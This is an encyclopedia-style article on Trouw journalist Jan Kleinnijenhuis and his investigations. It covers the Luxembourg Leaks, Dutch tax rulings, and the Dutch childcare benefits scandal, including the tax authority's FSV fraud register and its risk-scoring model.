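# Jan Kleinnijenhuis, investigative journalist at Trouw: career, investigations and prizes

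## Route into journalism and work before the benefits scandal

Jan Kleinnijenhuis is a Dutch investigative journalist at the daily newspaper *Trouw*. He is best known for exposing the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) with Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. In the scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and stopped their childcare allowance. TVgids.nl lists both men among the past winners of Journalist of the Year, an award of the trade magazine Villamedia. Kleinnijenhuis's documented work before the scandal covered the tax authorities' treatment of multinationals. A different Jan Kleinnijenhuis is a communication scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

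### The childcare allowance

The childcare allowance (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) is a state payment that covers part of a parent's childcare costs. The tax authority's Benefits division (*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*) paid, checked and reclaimed allowances. It paid the childcare allowance in advance, in monthly instalments based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care for the year, and parents paid the rest of the bill themselves. After the year ended, the division calculated the final entitlement and paid or reclaimed the difference. Some repayment was therefore normal, for example when a parent earned more than expected.

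The ruinous claims came from a stricter rule. For years the Benefits division held that parents had no right to any allowance for a given year unless they could prove they had paid the full cost of care, including their own share. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If care cost €12,000, the allowance was €10,000, and the parent could document only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the division could demand the whole €10,000 back over a gap of €500, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider.

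The number of people this harmed is still disputed. NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal* gives the familiar estimate of 26,000 parents and 70,000 children. The number of parents the state has recognised as victims is a separate figure, and the assessments behind it may be wrong. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in those assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), each had received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million. The ministry is not reclaiming the money. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that help for parents with a genuine claim had slowed as a result.

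### *Trouw* and the start of the record

Kleinnijenhuis was at *Trouw* by 10 November 2014, the date of a story listed on his author page at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that identifies him as one of the paper's journalists. ICIJ is a Washington-based organisation that shares leaked documents with newsrooms around the world. Its page for him has no biography and lists only one other story, also from late 2014. His education, first jobs, the year he joined *Trouw* and the posts he held there before 2018 are not on public record.

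Protestant members of the Dutch resistance founded *Trouw* in 1943 as an illegal newspaper during the German occupation. It is now one of the smaller national dailies, but it is more prominent in investigative reporting than its size would suggest. VVOJ's *Juryrapport 2021* ranks it second by nominations over five years for De Loep, the association's prize for Dutch and Flemish investigative journalism, with eight to NRC's twelve. Joop Bouma, a long-serving *Trouw* reporter and editor, co-founded VVOJ and had been an ICIJ member since 2001, according to ICIJ's *'A good idea and a serious topic'*. Through him, *Trouw* had a connection to cross-border investigations well before the first one on which Kleinnijenhuis's name appears.

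### Luxembourg Leaks, 2014

In that investigation, ICIJ and its partners examined how Luxembourg used tax rulings to let large companies cut the tax on profits they moved there. A ruling is a tax authority's written assurance to a company about how it will tax a structure the company plans to set up. More than 80 reporters in 26 countries worked through nearly 28,000 pages of confidential documents covering more than 340 companies. ICIJ's *About This Project* lists Kleinnijenhuis and his *Trouw* colleague Martijn Roessingh among five reporters in the Netherlands. The French journalist Edouard Perrin and the BBC had reported on some of the documents in 2012, but nobody had examined most of them. According to ICIJ's *Luxembourg Leaks*, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had helped its clients obtain at least 548 rulings between 2002 and 2010.

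The first stories appeared on 5 November 2014. Five days later, ICIJ published *Is Your Head Spinning?*, a guide in which Kleinnijenhuis explained to readers how to work through the documents themselves. The guide is the best evidence of how he handled this kind of material.

He advised starting with the charts. Most rulings contain two, one showing the company's current structure and one showing the structure it wants. The charts are useful because they leave out most of the group's subsidiaries and usually keep those that matter to the Luxembourg tax office. PwC often hid foreign subsidiaries behind code names, but a label such as "DutchCo" still points to the Netherlands. He then suggested going back to the first page, where the advisers explain the plan to the tax office and argue for the treatment they want at each step.

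He then told readers to look for two signs. The first was foreign profit paid to Luxembourg as interest. The interest rate on a profit participating loan is variable, and a company can set it so high that the interest equals its subsidiary's entire annual profit. Luxembourg treated such loans as debt, while most other countries treated them as equity. ICIJ found that many of the deals used such mismatches to avoid tax both in Luxembourg and elsewhere. The second sign was royalties. Luxembourg exempted 80 percent of income from intellectual property, which cut the effective tax rate on that income from 29 percent to about 6 percent. A company could move its brand names and patents there and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using them.

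Kleinnijenhuis wrote that nobody could understand everything in the rulings without help from an expert in international tax. Richard Brooks, a former British tax inspector, explained the company structures to the reporters in Brussels. Kleinnijenhuis suggested that reporters who could no longer make sense of the detail ask what the company actually made and sold, and whether it had any reason to be in Luxembourg. He also recommended buying the Luxembourg companies' annual accounts, which cost a few euros each from the public register. The accounts show how the plan in a ruling turned out and how much tax the company paid.

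The guide was too blunt in stating that Luxembourg companies paid no tax on interest income. A month later ICIJ published a second set of files, on Disney, Koch Industries and 33 other companies, in which the interest was taxed, though very lightly. Disney's internal lender in Luxembourg reported more than €1 billion in profit over four years and paid €2.8 million in income tax, a little over a quarter of 1 percent. It profited by lending at higher rates than it borrowed at. In one case, it borrowed €75 million within the group at 0.42 percent and lent it to a French subsidiary at 5.7 percent. Over a full year, it would pay about €315,000 in interest and receive about €4.3 million, earning the difference in Luxembourg.

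ICIJ's copy of the 34-step Disney ruling had no stamp of approval from the Luxembourg authorities, so the reporters used the company's publicly filed annual accounts to confirm that the steps had taken place. Disney replied that its worldwide tax rate had averaged 34 percent over five years and that ICIJ had misunderstood its position. Koch said it paid its taxes in accordance with the law.

The second story on Kleinnijenhuis's ICIJ page is the Center for Public Integrity's *Building a tax fairyland in Luxembourg in five not-so-easy steps*, which is bylined to Alison Fitzgerald Kodjak and Marina Walker Guevara. Kleinnijenhuis's contribution is unclear.

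The leak quickly led to a vote of no confidence in the European Parliament against Jean-Claude Juncker, who had just become president of the European Commission and had been prime minister of Luxembourg when it adopted many of these policies. He survived the vote and defended the rulings as legitimate, but conceded that the system was "not always in line with fiscal fairness". Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, said her staff would examine the leaked rulings for possible new cases. In Luxembourg, a single official, Marius Kohl, had approved thousands of deals over 22 years. A proposed law would give such decisions to a commission.

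### Dutch rulings and the Paradise Papers, 2016–2018

*Trouw* also reported on tax rulings issued by the Netherlands. In March 2017 the paper published details of a confidential 2015 report in which tax officials warned Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister, that the EU and the OECD were scrutinising many of the Dutch deals. Parliament had never seen the report, despite asking several times for more openness. Another newspaper, *Het Financieele Dagblad*, counted 14,619 advance agreements that the tax office had concluded with international companies since 1991 and 1,590 requests it had refused, so roughly nine in ten succeeded. DutchNews.nl's *Officials warned minister about big firm tax deals in secret report* (2017), which relays the *Trouw* story in English, names no reporter, so it does not show whether Kleinnijenhuis worked on it.

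The same caution applies to the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, because no published credit names Kleinnijenhuis. ICIJ's *Media partners* lists *Trouw* and *Het Financieele Dagblad* as the Dutch participants, and ICIJ's *Martijn Roessingh* confirms that Roessingh, a colleague of Kleinnijenhuis, took part. *Trouw* found that at least 200 offshore companies with Dutch links were active at the end of 2015, many of them belonging to small and medium-sized businesses, according to NL Times' *Many Netherlands small businesses use tax havens* (2016).

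The Paradise Papers were a leak from Appleby, a provider of offshore legal services, and the first Dutch stories about them appeared in November 2017. VVOJ's *Juryrapport De Loep 2017* (2018) names the seven Dutch and Belgian reporters whose work won a De Loep: Lars Bové, Kristof Clerix, Gaby de Groot, Kleinnijenhuis, Han Koch, Karlijn Kuijpers and Roessingh. They worked for *Trouw*, *Het Financieele Dagblad* and the Belgian titles *Knack* and *De Tijd*. The jury credited the series to all seven jointly, so Kleinnijenhuis's part in any single article remains unknown.

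*Trouw* used hundreds of the Appleby documents to investigate what the Netherlands had done for particular companies. One was Nike, which has had its European headquarters in Hilversum since 1999 and runs almost all its sales outside the United States through the Netherlands. Between 2010 and 2014, Nike moved more than €1 billion through the Netherlands to Bermuda, according to DutchNews.nl's *Nike, Procter & Gamble, benefit from Dutch tax deals, Paradise Papers show* (2017). When its Dutch tax deal expired, Nike switched to Dutch limited partnerships.

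The case that had consequences involved Procter & Gamble, the American maker of household goods. A Dutch ruling had allowed the company to move $676 million untaxed to the Cayman Islands, and *Trouw* reported that a single tax inspector had approved it, against the tax authority's own rules. Fox Business' *Netherlands Starts Review of Multinational Tax Deals* puts the Dutch tax at stake at $169 million, a quarter of the sum. Procter & Gamble denied avoiding tax and said it complied with "the letter and spirit of the law" everywhere. Its denial does not contradict *Trouw*'s finding, which concerned the tax authority's failure to follow its own rules. The reporting did not establish whether the company would have paid more under a properly approved ruling.

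The government responded within a day. On 8 November 2017 Menno Snel, who had just succeeded Wiebes, ordered a review of some 4,000 rulings, as DutchNews.nl's *Dutch tax minister orders review of 4,000 deals after Paradise Paper revelations* (2017) reported. Snel's letter to the lower house, published by the Tweede Kamer (2017), cites the articles in *Trouw* and *Het Financieele Dagblad* in a footnote, so the link between the reporting and the review is easy to establish. The letter also mentions a withholding tax on dividends, interest and royalties that flow to low-tax countries. The new coalition had already agreed on that measure, so the reporters cannot take credit for it.

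The results came in February 2018 and showed that the tax authority had drawn up 78 of 4,462 rulings wrongly, or fewer than one in fifty, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch tax minister tightens up advance rulings* (2018). Snel told parliament that a team of specialists might soon be the only officials allowed to conclude such deals, many of which local inspectors had made until then. The low error rate suggests that the Procter & Gamble ruling was unusual. It is less relevant to an arrangement like Nike's, where the objection was to what the rules allowed. Snel was responsible for the whole tax authority, including the Benefits division.

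## How Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein investigated the tax authority

The investigation of the Benefits division grew out of the case of Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven that matched parents with childminders who looked after children at home. In 2013, after a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim allowances, MPs demanded tougher action against fraud. That year the tax authority set up CAF (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*), a team that pursued intermediaries suspected of helping people commit fraud. Dadim became its eleventh case, CAF 11.

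### From one agency to 235 parents

Snel gave the official version of the case in his letter to MPs of 11 October, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2018). The municipal health service had reported concerns about the agency. Early in 2014 inspectors visited the agency and about 20 of its childminders, and found many errors in the records. The Benefits division then stopped the allowance of 235 parents who used the agency, from 1 September 2014. It invited them to the tax office to prove they were entitled to the money, and decided that most were not.

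The inspectors had grounds to doubt the agency's bookkeeping, but they had not shown that any particular parent had cheated or had known of anything wrong at Dadim. The division still cut off the whole group and left each parent to prove a claim without explaining which papers it wanted. More than half of the parents later turned out to be entitled to an allowance, according to the tax publisher Nextens. The finance ministry's *Factsheets over CAF 11* (2019) counts 302 parents in the whole case, which is why the usual figure is about 300.

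Press accounts often describe CAF, somewhat inaccurately, as the team that stopped the allowances. In *CAF 11*, an internal account, the team's staff wrote that they passed their findings to the Benefits division, which decided what to do with them. They had an interest in saying so, but an independent committee came to the same view. According to Advocatie, a news site for lawyers, the committee found in its draft report that CAF staff had shared findings from an audit of Dadim and had played no part in stopping its customers' payments. The draft went unpublished for a long time because the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, withdrew the complaint behind it in 2022.

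### The lawyer and the MP

González Pérez was a legal-aid lawyer in Helmond, near Eindhoven, and the wife of Dadim's owner. In a 2021 interview with Advocatie, she said he had shown her a few letters in 2014 that stopped parents' allowances without explanation. She assumed the parents only had to send in their papers. When the division began rejecting their objections that autumn, again without reasons, she took one mother's case to court. Her marriage gave her a personal stake in clearing the agency, but the judges agreed with her about the parents. She won in November 2015 and again at the Council of State in March 2017.

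Her victories did not settle the other cases, and 140 similar objections were still undecided when the National Ombudsman opened an investigation in November 2016. The Ombudsman's report of August 2017 recommended apologies and compensation. But officials regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved, according to *Ongekend onrecht*, the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report of December 2020.

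González Pérez had meanwhile been negotiating with the tax authority's managers about compensation. When the talks broke down, she wrote to Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP who was already looking into the tax authority. He replied within ten minutes and asked his first parliamentary questions in July 2017. His party joined the government that autumn, so he spent the following years pressing ministers of his own coalition.

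According to Advocatie, these questions and the answers to them, which were on the public record, drew *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws to the case. Kleinnijenhuis credits the lawyer. "It began with her," he says on the jacket of a book about González Pérez, as reproduced by the online Bibliotheek. Renske Leijten, the Socialist Party MP who took up the parents' cause alongside Omtzigt, wrote the book.

### The first stories, 2018

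The television programme *Nieuwsuur* had already reported that the tax authority withheld documents in a court case, and MPs cited its report in questions that Snel (2018) responded to on 24 April. *Trouw* was publishing about the affair by 6 September 2018. In an exchange that day, Omtzigt reminded Snel that he had first denied that a document existed, then let MPs read it in confidence, and found more only after *Trouw* had published (Omtzigt and Snel, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). RTL Nieuws also reported on the case that month.

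By 19 September *Trouw* had published another story about the tax authority's continuing failure to give courts complete files. It concerned a parent whose case an Amsterdam court had heard on 10 September. One of the missing notes, from December 2014, instructed staff not to tell the parent about the investigation and recorded the outcome as "no award". Snel confirmed the wording in a second exchange with Omtzigt under the same title (Omtzigt and Snel, 2018). He described the note as guidance between colleagues, meant to keep the agency from learning that it was under investigation, but conceded that the court should have seen it.

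The judge ruled on 25 September that the division had given too little reason for stopping the allowance. He also declined to order the release of more internal notes, saying they would not have changed his decision. *Trouw* had therefore exposed a breach of the parent's right to a complete file, but the breach did not affect the outcome. Omtzigt cited the newspaper without a byline in his questions, so they do not show which of the September stories Kleinnijenhuis wrote. Nextens reported that *Trouw* also obtained internal papers showing that the division had deliberately rejected objections from parents whose allowance it had wrongly stopped.

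Snel apologised to the parents and to parliament in his October letter. He admitted that the division had stopped payments too quickly, taken too long to assess the claims and told parents and MPs too little. He offered €500 for every half-year beyond two years that an objection had taken. A parent who had waited four years would get €2,000, while some parents faced repayment demands of tens of thousands of euros. He had also ordered a search of the division's computer systems for missing documents. Auditors identified millions of files to search by keyword. The reporters later investigated that search.

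### Two newsrooms, one set of documents

Pieter Klein reported on the affair for RTL Nieuws, the news service of the commercial broadcaster RTL, and also wrote columns about it. Finance ministry officials checked at least one of the columns in *Informeren Kamer*, an internal factsheet from 2019 that also dealt with questions from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws about the tax authority's use of nationality. The officials concluded that Snel had misinformed parliament on several points. For example, he had dated the health service's inquiry into Dadim to 2013, when it had taken place in 2011. MPs received the factsheet only in December 2020.

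By 2019 the two newsrooms were filing joint information requests under the *Wet openbaarheid van bestuur* (Wob), the open government law at the time. They shared confidential documents but published separately. Kleinnijenhuis has the only byline on *Trouw*'s main story of November 2019, although he credits the documents to both newsrooms. The story does not explain how the partnership began or how he and Klein divided the work.

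The two reporters kept their sources anonymous. Secrecy mattered because the tax authority had hunted for the whistleblower after internal papers appeared in parents' court cases. According to Kleinnijenhuis, Snel knew about the hunt. One insider whose name has since become known is Joop Hack, a tax authority employee who gave the lawyer González Pérez documents that were missing from her clients' files. Hack has always maintained that he was simply doing his job. His help to González Pérez does not show that he was also a source for the reporters.

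The reporters and the MPs depended on one another. Parliamentary questions obliged Snel to commit to an answer, which the reporters could then compare with documents he had not released. New disclosures gave MPs material for further questions. In *De onbetrouwbare overheid*, Omtzigt credits the slow uncovering of the affair to years of questioning by himself, Leijten, Klein, Kleinnijenhuis and González Pérez. He is not a neutral judge of his own part, but his order of events is consistent with the dates, since González Pérez and he were at work more than a year before *Trouw*'s stories of September 2018.

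### The fraud management team

One of the main disclosures of 2019 was that senior officials had approved the treatment of the CAF 11 parents, whose allowances were stopped unlawfully and without a proper investigation. Sources confirmed to *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws that the approval came from a fraud management team, which the government had set up in May 2013 with senior officials from the tax authority and the finance ministry. According to Nextens, its members included the general director of the tax authority, the director of its criminal investigation service (FIOD) and the director of the Benefits division.

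The disclosure placed responsibility with the people who ran the service. Until then, it had been possible to blame an overzealous unit lower down. The reporters had made a Wob request for the relevant papers, and Snel confirmed that he had received them. He said he needed a careful and complete analysis before reaching a judgement. It remained unclear whether Wiebes, Snel's predecessor, had known that officials were breaking the law.

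### The story of 26 November 2019

By the autumn of 2019 few people still defended what had happened to the Dadim parents. In November a committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner reported that the parents had never had a chance of escaping the fraud investigation, and recommended generous compensation. That report dealt only with CAF 11. The Socialist Party had collected some 280 complaints through a hotline and handed them to Snel in August. It was still unclear how many other groups of parents the tax authority had treated in the same way.

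Snel had always maintained that he had received "no external signals" of mistakes in other CAF cases. Early in the year, MPs had asked him how many such cases there were and requested the evaluation of each one (Tweede Kamer, 2019). They did not receive the evaluations, but *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained them, and on 26 November Kleinnijenhuis (2019) described their contents in *Staatssecretaris Snel misleidt de Kamer in toeslagenaffaire*.

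The evaluations dated from 2015, and the tax authority had known of them since March of that year. They recorded how much each fraud investigation had yielded in reclaimed allowances. They also recorded that many parents had objected after losing their allowance, and that in almost every case the division had stopped the payments without definitive proof of fraud by the childminding agency. Kleinnijenhuis reported that courts later convicted some of the agencies, which suggests that not all the suspicions were baseless, but added that it was unclear whether the parents could have known.

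The number of objections was strikingly high, and Taxence, a tax news site, saw this as a sign that something might be wrong. In CAF 11, nearly all the parents whose claims the division refused after reviewing their papers lodged an objection, according to a summary of internal documents published by the Tweede Kamer. Snel had told Omtzigt in 2018 that objections to inheritance tax assessments usually ran at about 10 percent, which gives a rough idea of what the service considered normal, although that is a different tax.

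Mass objections suggest that many of the parents were honest, because a person who has invented a childcare claim has good reason to avoid a second examination. But González Pérez found that parents had to lodge a formal objection just to learn why their payments had stopped, so some may have objected for that reason alone. Either way, the figures should have worried the managers who received them, since they were a sign of wrong decisions, unexplained decisions or both.

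The evaluations prove only what the tax authority knew, so Kleinnijenhuis relied on notes addressed to Snel to show what Snel himself knew. An action plan that Snel received on 20 September 2018 raised the possibility of considering damages in all CAF cases. Little more than a week later, the tax authority decided not to search for further victims, and Snel received a note about this decision. He had therefore known for 14 months that the problem might extend beyond Dadim. His statement about external signals could still be literally true, because these warnings came from inside his own service, but it left MPs with a false impression.

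Kleinnijenhuis also explained how the evaluations had stayed out of sight. From September 2018 officials had moved the documents to a secure computer environment, where the investigators whom Snel sent to search the Benefits division's systems did not look. Notes show that Snel was informed of this but did not tell parliament. The reporters knew the contents of the evaluations from the leak, and an inventory of the secure environment officially confirmed where the documents were. The ministry had released the inventory a week earlier in response to the request by RTL Nieuws and *Trouw*.

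Officials had also dropped from the search a check of who was authorised to use which of the division's systems, saying it would have "no added value", Nextens reported. Snel said the released papers confirmed that the ministry had not obstructed the search, and he put off answering questions about it from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. Omtzigt and Leijten were furious.

Snel's reply to the November story did not dispute the contents of the documents. His spokesperson did not answer questions about when Snel had learned of the evaluations and why he had kept them from parliament. Only four days earlier, Snel had again refused to release them. The spokesperson said that the ministry had not had "the specific CAF cases" in mind, and that it would turn to them once Donner's committee and the government's audit service had finished their work.

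Two governing parties, Omtzigt's Christian Democrats and the liberal VVD, joined Labour and the Socialists in demanding an immediate explanation and all the documents. Omtzigt said that withholding them had made the parents wait far longer than necessary for a solution. The Labour MP Henk Nijboer accused Snel of trying to hide documents that did not suit him.

Snel resigned on 18 December 2019, 22 days after the story appeared. The article was one of several pressures on him, along with Donner's findings and more than two years of parliamentary questions. He had already apologised for how his service treated the parents of one agency, mostly before he took office, but after the article he had to answer for what he himself had kept from parliament about the other agencies.

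### The disclosures of 2021

Withheld information remained an issue after Snel left. The parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020. On 5 January 2021, ten days before the government resigned over the scandal, MPs sent ministers the questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021). Many of the questions concerned the minutes of the tax authority's management meetings, which the finance ministry had released in November 2020 in response to Wob requests, without first informing the inquiry. MPs asked whether officials had told reporters from RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* in July that a decision was only weeks away. If so, the delay had kept important evidence from the inquiry while it prepared its hearings.

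The same list cites a 2017 document for new staff who handled court appeals. It told them to leave the reports that had started a CAF case off the list of documents for the court and to keep those reports in the division's own file. This fits what *Trouw* reported in September 2018 and makes it hard to attribute the incomplete files to individual misjudgements, as Snel did at the time.

In April 2021 the government released cabinet minutes about the affair, and how Omtzigt had been treated became part of the dispute. In a Tweede Kamer debate, one MP accused Wopke Hoekstra and Hugo de Jonge, ministers from Omtzigt's party, of trying to silence him.

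In June 2021, *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published reconstructions of what had happened to a memo by Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Benefits division. Palmen had written in March 2017, after González Pérez's victory at the Council of State, that the tax authority had acted reprehensibly and ought to compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in October 2020. According to the reconstructions, an official at a meeting on 4 June 2019 telephoned her to ask whether she still had it. She emailed it at once, and those at the meeting passed it around. The ministry's most senior civil servant was there and immediately grasped its importance.

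If that is correct, top officials had the memo 16 months before the public learned of it. The accounting firm PwC, which examined the memo's history for the government, wrote in a September 2021 draft that the memo had not been on the table at the meeting. PwC left that statement out of its final report. MPs asked why, and whether the firm had asked its interviewees about the reporters' version.

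## Reporting on fraud lists and risk scoring, and work since

From 2019, *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws also investigated how the tax authority chose whom to check. They reported on a register of suspected fraudsters, the use of nationality as a warning sign, and software that scored allowance applications. Other outlets usually credited these stories to the two newsrooms without naming a reporter. Kleinnijenhuis's byline is certain for three *Trouw* articles from 2020, dated 7 July, 14 November and 27 November, and for an interview in April 2022, but his part in the other stories is undocumented.

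### Nationality as a warning sign

In May 2019 *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws reported that the Dutch Data Protection Authority (*Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*) was examining whether the tax authority had engaged in ethnic profiling. According to Nextens, two complaints had prompted the inquiry. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in an Excel file. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their allowance. A columnist for the IT magazine Computable (2020) recalled that reporters from the two newsrooms had telephoned him in May 2019, mainly about the selection of people with a second nationality.

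A spreadsheet of nationalities does not prove that officials used it to decide whom to investigate. A year later the newsrooms had firmer evidence, though it concerned tax returns, not allowances. On 11 May 2020 *Trouw* reported that the tax authority had admitted selecting more than 11,000 people for extra checks between 2012 and 2015, partly because they had a second nationality. Nextens reported that the selection rule had five criteria. The tax authority kept the other four secret, but it was clear that a person who met all four and had only one nationality was not selected, so the second nationality was decisive for everyone who was.

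Journalists' questions also led to a correction. On 28 April ministers assured MPs that risk models now included a person's first nationality only where the law allowed it and the work required it. Journalists asked about that passage the next day, and while preparing the answers, officials found that it was not entirely correct. The finance ministry told parliament so on 11 May (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020). Four days later MPs submitted questions about the *Trouw* article, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020).

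Senior officials had been looking into the matter for months. Snel had promised parliament that nationality would no longer be a selection criterion, and the tax authority's head office then asked its departments where they still used it and on what legal basis. The director-general received the results in January 2020, in the Belastingdienst's *Gebruik van nationaliteit in risicomodellen* (2020). Even so, one income tax rule remained in effect. The Ministerie van Financiën later explained that officials had decided in August 2019 to leave it out of the rules for 2020 but overlooked that the 2019 rules would still apply to returns for 2019.

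### The FSV and Project 1043

The FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was the tax authority's internal register of people linked to suspected fraud. *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws disclosed it in early 2020. *Vormgeven aan schadebeleid*, a report on compensation for people on the list, says they could face extra checks or be refused permission to pay a debt in instalments. They did not know they were listed, so they could not contest it. Some entries rested on information that nobody could verify.

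The first reports gave a figure of 180,000 people and a starting date of 2001, according to Nextens. The tax authority now dates the FSV from 2012 to 27 February 2020, when it switched the system off for breaking privacy rules, and has written to more than 270,000 people about their registration, according to the Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*. The 2001 date probably includes older registers. Staff drew up the first version of an internal privacy assessment in January 2019, according to the revision history of the Belastingdienst's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling (GEB /PIA) Rijksdienst FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening)* (2019), and the register stayed in use for another 13 months.

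Kleinnijenhuis's article of 7 July 2020 covered a related hunt for fraud among income tax filers. From 2012, under the code name Project 1043, the tax authority singled out people who claimed large deductions, such as those for medical costs or gifts to charity. It rejected deductions it had previously approved, left taxpayers to prove they were honest, and flagged them for years of further checks. Nextens, relaying the joint investigation, reported that tens of thousands of people were affected.

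The code had already appeared in documents released under the Wob in November 2019, and MPs had asked about it. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, their questions led the tax authority's interim director-general to order a fact-finding inquiry. Official researchers later found that the project and the register were closely connected. Analysts screened incoming tax returns for signs of fraud before the ordinary selection began, which was known as "detection at the gate". According to PwC, this screening produced almost 92,000 FSV registrations of private individuals and almost 11,000 of small and medium-sized businesses. The screening could also lead to the intensive supervision that Kleinnijenhuis had described.

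On 14 November 2020, days before the parliamentary inquiry's main hearings, Kleinnijenhuis published a guide to who had known what in the benefits scandal. His article of 27 November reported that the tax authority had refused parents payment arrangements without good reason. Under the standard arrangement, debtors paid what they could afford for two years, after which the tax authority stopped collecting the rest. Parents whom officials had labelled as acting with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" could not use it. An internal memo of 2016 recommended applying that label automatically to anyone with a childcare allowance debt above €3,000. It is unclear whether officials followed the advice. If they did, they judged guilt by the size of the debt alone, which required no sophisticated software.

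### How the risk classification model worked

The tax authority developed the risk classification model in 2013 for the rent and childcare allowances, according to a report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of parliament. The model was self-learning and used data to identify which characteristics went together with a higher chance of error or fraud. Officials supplied the possible indicators but did not set the weight of each one.

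The data on an application included the applicant's income, whether he or she was Dutch, and how many people and how many children were registered at the address. The model combined these indicators. For example, two people at one address may be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children. The second household would be unusual for a childcare claim, so the number of residents meant little until it was combined with the number of children. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told MPs that it could not isolate the effect of any single indicator on the score over time, because the model combined all of them in this way.

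Each application received one risk score, and those with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. Staff could see that a score was high but not why. The human rights organisation Amnesty International therefore treats the model as a "black box", which its report *Xenofobe Machines* (2021) defines as a system whose inputs and results are visible but whose inner workings are unknown to the user. Staff could ask the parent for evidence and, if it fell short, reduce or stop the allowance and reclaim money. The score itself only determined which parents had to prove their claim under the strict rule on full repayment.

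An example with invented numbers shows how income could affect who is checked. Suppose 10,000 applications arrive in a month and staff have time to check 100. The hundredth-highest score is 0.80, so staff check applications that score at least that. Two single parents each claim an unusually large number of hours and have changed their claim twice. One earns €40,000 and scores 0.77. The other earns €18,000 and scores 0.84, so only she has to send in her papers. A third parent also earns €18,000 but claims ordinary hours and has changed nothing. He scores 0.30 and is not checked.

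In the example, low income pushes an application over the threshold only because its other features have already brought it close. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* likewise found that a high value on one indicator alone did not put anyone in the highest risk group.

In November 2021 the Benefits division confirmed to *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws that the model had used low income as an indicator several times, with varying thresholds, since at least March 2016, according to the magazine LINDA. A higher income lowered the risk score. The practice weighed most heavily on the parents with the most to lose, because the state paid up to 96 percent of childcare costs for those on the lowest incomes, which made a full reclaim larger.

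MPs also pressed for openness about the model. After Amnesty published its report in October 2021, they demanded that the government release the model within a day, but the ministry replied that it needed longer. On 23 November, just after the story about low incomes came out, the MP Renske Leijten complained that parliament once again had to learn from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws what it had long been asking the ministry, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2021). The ministry released documents on the model three days later.

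By then the division had not used the model for two years. It had stopped in November 2019 to free staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints, according to the letter the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) sent with the documents. The division's managers shut the model down permanently only in July 2020, on the grounds that it did not comply with European privacy law. They approved the required privacy assessment in March 2021.

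### The model and CAF 11

Officials, not the model, targeted the parents in CAF 11, and did so because the parents used the agency Dadim, regardless of their individual applications. In many CAF cases, officials assumed without supporting figures that 80 percent of those involved were fraudulent and 20 percent innocent. The model scored individual applications nationwide, and parents could receive a high score whichever agency they used.

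Some accounts lose this difference. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, which applies the work of philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg to the affair, introduces the scandal through the model and its built-in prejudices. Amnesty International, one of the model's harshest critics, is more careful. Its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention. The separation was not complete, since the division also passed risk scores to its screening team and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. But blaming the algorithm for everything leaves out the managers who approved the treatment of the CAF 11 parents and the courts that accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

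### The Data Protection Authority's findings

In July 2020, the regulator that the newsrooms had written about in May 2019 reported three violations by the Benefits division. The division had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality after it no longer needed them, and in May 2018 its systems still held these records for about 1.4 million people. It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk classification model. It had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud, which is closer to CAF's work. The regulator called these practices unlawful, discriminatory and improper.

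The findings confirmed the suspicion that *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had reported, but the regulator did not call the practice ethnic profiling, because the division held no data on race or ethnic origin and so could not, under privacy law, have profiled people by it. The ministers had used a broader definition in their letter of May 2020, which covered any use of nationality in enforcement without objective justification. The finding of discrimination holds under either definition. The regulator also complained that the tax authority had not cooperated with its investigation. Niels Markus, not Kleinnijenhuis, reported this for *Trouw*.

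In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the three violations. In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for the FSV. Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, so none of the money went to the people affected. The Ministry of Finance conceded that the tax authority should never have used the FSV or screened tax returns in this way, and said it was working on possible compensation for people on the list.

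Removing nationality from a model can still leave unequal treatment in place. Amnesty warns about proxies, which are neutral-looking details, such as a postcode, that correlate with nationality or ethnic origin. Income can also be a proxy if people with a migration background earn less on average.

### Work since 2021

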